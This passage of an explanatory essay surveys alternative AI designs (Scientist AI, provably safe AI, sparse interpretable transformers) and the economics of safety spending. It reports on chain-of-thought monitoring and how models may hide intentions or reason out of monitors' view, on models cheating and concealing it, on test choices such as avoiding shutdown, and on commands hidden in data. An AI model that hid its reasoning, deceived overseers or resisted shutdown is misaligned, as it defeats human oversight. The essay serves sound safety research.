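*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main danger comes from AI systems that pursue goals of their own. It proposes an alternative, Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. One part would propose theories to account for the available data, and another would answer questions with probabilities. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that checks what an AI agent is about to do. LawZero, a non-profit where Yoshua Bengio leads research, is developing it.

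Bengio and his co-authors fear that imitating human text gives today's language models human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewarding answers people like teaches the models to flatter or deceive. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scientist AI would avoid both problems.

Software would first rewrite most of the training text as records of what people said. A post claiming that a herb cures migraine would become "a forum user wrote in 2019 that this herb cures migraine", which is true whether or not the herb works. To explain why such posts exist, the system would have to estimate how likely the herb is to work and weigh this against other explanations, such as advertising.

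Developers would also train the system on a fixed set of data and score it only on how well its probabilities fit that data, never on what happens after it gives an answer. It could predict that its own forecast would cause a run on a bank, but causing one would not improve its score.

Separate software would release or withhold each answer. It would use the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer, then compare the two in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If an answer raised the probability of a successful cyberattack from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3. If the limit on the increase were 1, the software would withhold the answer.

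The safety case leads to a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by training error. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and C to be small because training does not reward those errors.

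They acknowledge that the bound follows by simple algebra from an assumed limit on C. Nobody has measured C or R for a real system. R is especially hard to estimate because random initialisation would practically never produce a predictor as accurate as a useful one, so there would be nothing to count. The safety case also does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. It states what the text-rewriting software must achieve, but not how to build it.

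LawZero's research page lists papers but no released Scientist AI model. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and that its immediate goal was to build a guardrail for other companies' models. The same month, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and test the core components at scale. Bengio says in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that LawZero has since turned to shorter-term goals. It now wants to show that developers can train AI without almost systematically leading it to cheat and hide the cheating.

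A guardrail works alongside existing models, so lock-in to those models would not prevent its use, though it may still be expensive. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio thinks a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, and he wants donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training one on the scale of the leading models. His nonprofit, LawZero, began with $30 million.

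Nobody knows how much performance Scientist AI would give up. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but customers want more than accurate predictions. Developers have made today's agents good at long tasks largely by rewarding them for results, and Scientist AI's training rules out rewarding it for the effects its answers have in the world. Separate software would have to supply the ability to act, and nobody has shown that this would work as well as today's agents.

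### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers prove an AI system safe before they use it. Developers would need a mathematical model of the part of the world the system affects, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier to check the proof that the system will stay within those limits.

A safety proof for a warehouse robot might show that it never moves faster than walking pace within two metres of a person. The proof would hold only for the warehouse as modelled. If the model covered only dry floors and somebody spilled oil, the robot could obey every proven rule and still hit a worker.

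Engineers have proved some ordinary software correct. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. The proof took about 20 person-years, but the kernel ran about as fast as comparable ones. AI agents that can write proofs might reduce that work, as they have reduced the work of porting code.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme based on these ideas. But the systems proven so far are components and controllers for narrow tasks, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a general-purpose assistant with such a guarantee. The main drawback would be that a system that acted only where it had a proof would have to decline much of what people now ask of chatbots. A developer can state precisely what counts as a collision, but not what counts as harmful advice to a grieving customer.

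### Networks that people can read

A more modest aim is to build a network whose workings people can follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers with nearly all of their weights set to zero, so that each part depended on only a few others. They could then isolate the part that did a simple task, such as closing a Python string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. These parts were about one-sixteenth the size of the equivalent parts in ordinary transformers with similar training error.

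But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Some of that gap is an example of Hooker's hardware lottery, because today's chips suit full matrices and gain little from the zeros in sparse ones.

Gao and colleagues have also begun to use sparse networks to explain ordinary ones. If that works for large models, developers could get some of the benefit without replacing their current systems.

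None of these three designs is ready to replace a leading language model. But as with the rivals of the light-water reactor, this is weak evidence about what they could have become with equal funding.

### The case for keeping today's language models

A transformer with 100 layers can carry out only about 100 steps in a row before it produces a token. To solve a problem that needs more steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this gives people a rare chance to check an AI system's reasoning. A model that needed many steps to plan a deception might have to write the plan down, and another program could look for it.

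A successor that reasoned in internal states instead of text could prevent people from monitoring its reasoning by reading it. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information. If the network instead passed 4,096 16-bit numbers straight to its next step, it could carry 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as much. That capacity might make the system more capable, so developers have a reason to want it, but nobody could read the numbers as they read a sentence. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend that developers consider how a new architecture would affect monitoring before they adopt it. Bengio is a co-author, so he supports both replacing the present approach and preserving one of its advantages, reasoning that people can read.

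Even in today's systems, written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model reaches its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint placed in a question, it mentioned doing so only 25% of the time. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks that need long reasoning. Training can also make the text less informative without any change of architecture. For example, if developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out.

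In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. This supports the warning that the advantage is fragile, but it weakens the argument for staying with language models, because doing so evidently doesn't guarantee that their reasoning will remain readable.

Supporters of today's models also point out that these models learn human language and concepts before they can do great harm. A developer can tell a model in plain words not to cheat a customer, and the model already has a rough idea of what cheating is. A system that learned mainly by trial and error might become very capable first, and its developers might have to express the same rule as a formula. This is an advantage for today's models, but a model that understands what cheating is may still cheat.

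Models may also learn the wrong lessons from the human text. To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They described situations to each model and asked it to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. They wrote extra training documents to match some of the questions and held out the others to see whether the effects would extend to them.

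| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus about 1% documents on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus about 1% documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing people's writing about AI from the training data led the models to make better choices, so learning from human text has drawbacks as well as benefits. But developers can also use the influence of such writing to improve a model, as the last row shows.

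If today's language models are safer than their likely successors, lock-in protects people by delaying the switch. But this protection is unreliable, because which designs are held back depends on their value to customers, not their safety. In the earlier example with a network benefit of 15, later users stay with the old technology unless the new one is worth at least 15 more to them. They would adopt a successor with unreadable reasoning if it were worth 20 more to them, but not a safer one worth only 7 more to them, with the rest of its benefit going to other people. A rule requiring developers to keep reasoning readable would protect that feature more directly, without holding back safer designs that complied.

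### Adding safety to the installed base

Many safeguards don't depend on a model's architecture. A bank can stop an agent from emptying an account by letting it read balances but not make transfers. This restriction works equally well for a transformer, a hybrid or a text diffusion model. Developers can also test a model before release and withhold it if it fails, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

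Tice and colleagues' results suggest that training can change behaviour a great deal within one architecture. Training a model on documents about well-behaved AI improved its behaviour, and the improvement survived the later stages of training that turn a model into an assistant. When the researchers also instructed the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of the base model's training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could improve an existing model without paying for a complete new training run.

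The test was fairly easy, however. Each question offered two written answers, so guessing would have given 50%, close to the 45% from the model trained on ordinary web text. Choosing the better of two answers is also much simpler than behaving well through days of work with real tools. Unexpectedly, after the later training, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI did better than the one trained on ordinary web text, so developers can't yet assume they know how a given set of documents will affect the finished product.

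Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven safety techniques. They find that learning from human or AI feedback, training a strong model with a weaker supervisor, and inspecting or altering a network's internal activity are largely compatible with how developers train models today. Two techniques fit less easily because they assume that a model gains its abilities and good behaviour in the same process. In one, AI systems debate in front of a human judge. In the other, a person breaks a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, then uses the results to train a stronger one. Scientist AI, the seventh technique, uses neural networks but needs new architectures and training methods, and it is unclear whether developers could combine it with the usual methods.

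Compatible safeguards can share weaknesses. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same circumstances, all ten fail together 10% of the time. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many existing techniques share ways of failing.

A different architecture has some value even if it is no safer than the present one, because it may fail for different reasons. Suppose a safeguard based on a language model fails 10% of the time. If a second, similar safeguard also fails 10% of the time, and half of its failures have a cause shared with the first, both will fail together just over 5% of the time. If the second safeguard instead fails 20% of the time but for unrelated reasons, both will fail together only 2% of the time. Society could therefore gain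 from developing a different kind of AI as a check on language models without replacing them. Dung and Mai also recommend keeping unused methods in reserve. If AI systems began to resist shutdown, for example, developers could switch to a training method that made this less likely.

Better permissions and training do not remove a problem that comes from the architecture itself, such as the lack of a clear separation between instructions and data. Limiting an agent's access reduces the damage that commands hidden in data can do, but it also reduces the work the agent can do for its owner. If the lost work grows as agents take on more responsibility, customers might eventually prefer an architecture that doesn't need these restrictions.

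### Whether customers would pay for safety

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is what developers give up to make an AI system safe. This is often performance, but it can also be money, time or computing power. Dung and Mai point out that developers are more tempted to avoid the tax when it is higher. For example, developers could prevent catastrophes by building nothing better than the AI of 2010, but hardly anyone would agree to that.

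Recent measurements of how much safety methods reduce ability or increase computing needs vary enormously by method. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered the scores of Tice and colleagues' models by at most 4 percentage points on average across seven tests of ability. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found that safety training made reasoning models worse at reasoning, by an amount that depended heavily on the training examples. The sparse transformers needed at least 100 times as much computing power. Nobody can yet measure these effects for Scientist AI or a general-purpose system with proofs.

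Even a small loss of performance may discourage customers from adopting safer systems. Many of OpenRouter's customers kept paying far more for closed models that performed only somewhat better than open ones, although switching costs may partly explain this. Such customers would accept lower performance only if accidents cost them more.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models what they would pay. One company supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency suffers the fine or the damage to its reputation. Both the supplier and the agencies can pay for more safety training. An agency's cost of serving a customer is

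c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here k is the agency's own safety investment and n is the supplier's, with n = 1 before the supplier spends anything. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the supplier's general-purpose data suits each agency less well than its own data does. The agency's loss from accidents is measured by b, the rate at which training reduces accidents by β, and the loss that remains after perfect training by a. Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes the model less useful, and includes any unavoidable alignment tax in a.

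Each agency tops up the supplier's work until total safety, k + n^ρ, reaches

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the price of a unit of safety training and A is the effect of the agency's costs on its profit. To take an illustrative case, if β is 1 and bA/λ is 10,000, the total is 100. If the supplier provides 30 of this, each agency adds 70. A regulator who made the supplier provide 60 would not make the chatbots any safer, because the agencies would cut their own contribution to 40. The rule would raise total safety only if it required more than 100 from the supplier, or if it applied to the finished chatbots.

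Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. With five agencies, β still at 1, and services that are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each agency aims for about 50% more safety than would maximise that total. The supplier may invest too little, because its work benefits every agency but it negotiates a separate fee with each one and captures only part of the gain.

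Firms consider only the accident damage they pay for. With β at 1, agencies that bear a quarter of the damage choose half as much safety as they would if they bore all of it, and accidents happen twice as often. Higher fines raise b, the share of damage they bear, and bring safety closer to the level they would choose if they bore all of it. A strict enough minimum standard would also raise safety, but it would reduce profits and might drive the supplier out of the market.

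The model covers small, frequent errors that extra training data can reduce, and leaves out catastrophic risks. It also assumes that a regulator can enforce its rules perfectly and that AI is not useful enough for one firm to drive out the others. Its main version has a single supplier. Within those limits, it gives a reason to expect customers to pay for some safety even without regulation.

But that spending could make a safer successor harder to sell. In the example, raising total safety from 1 to 100 removes 99% of the accident costs that training can prevent. A new architecture that prevented the remaining accidents would save an agency only the last 1% of those costs, plus the money it now spends on safety training. The agency would have almost no reason to pay for a lower risk of catastrophe, because the benefit would go mostly to other people.
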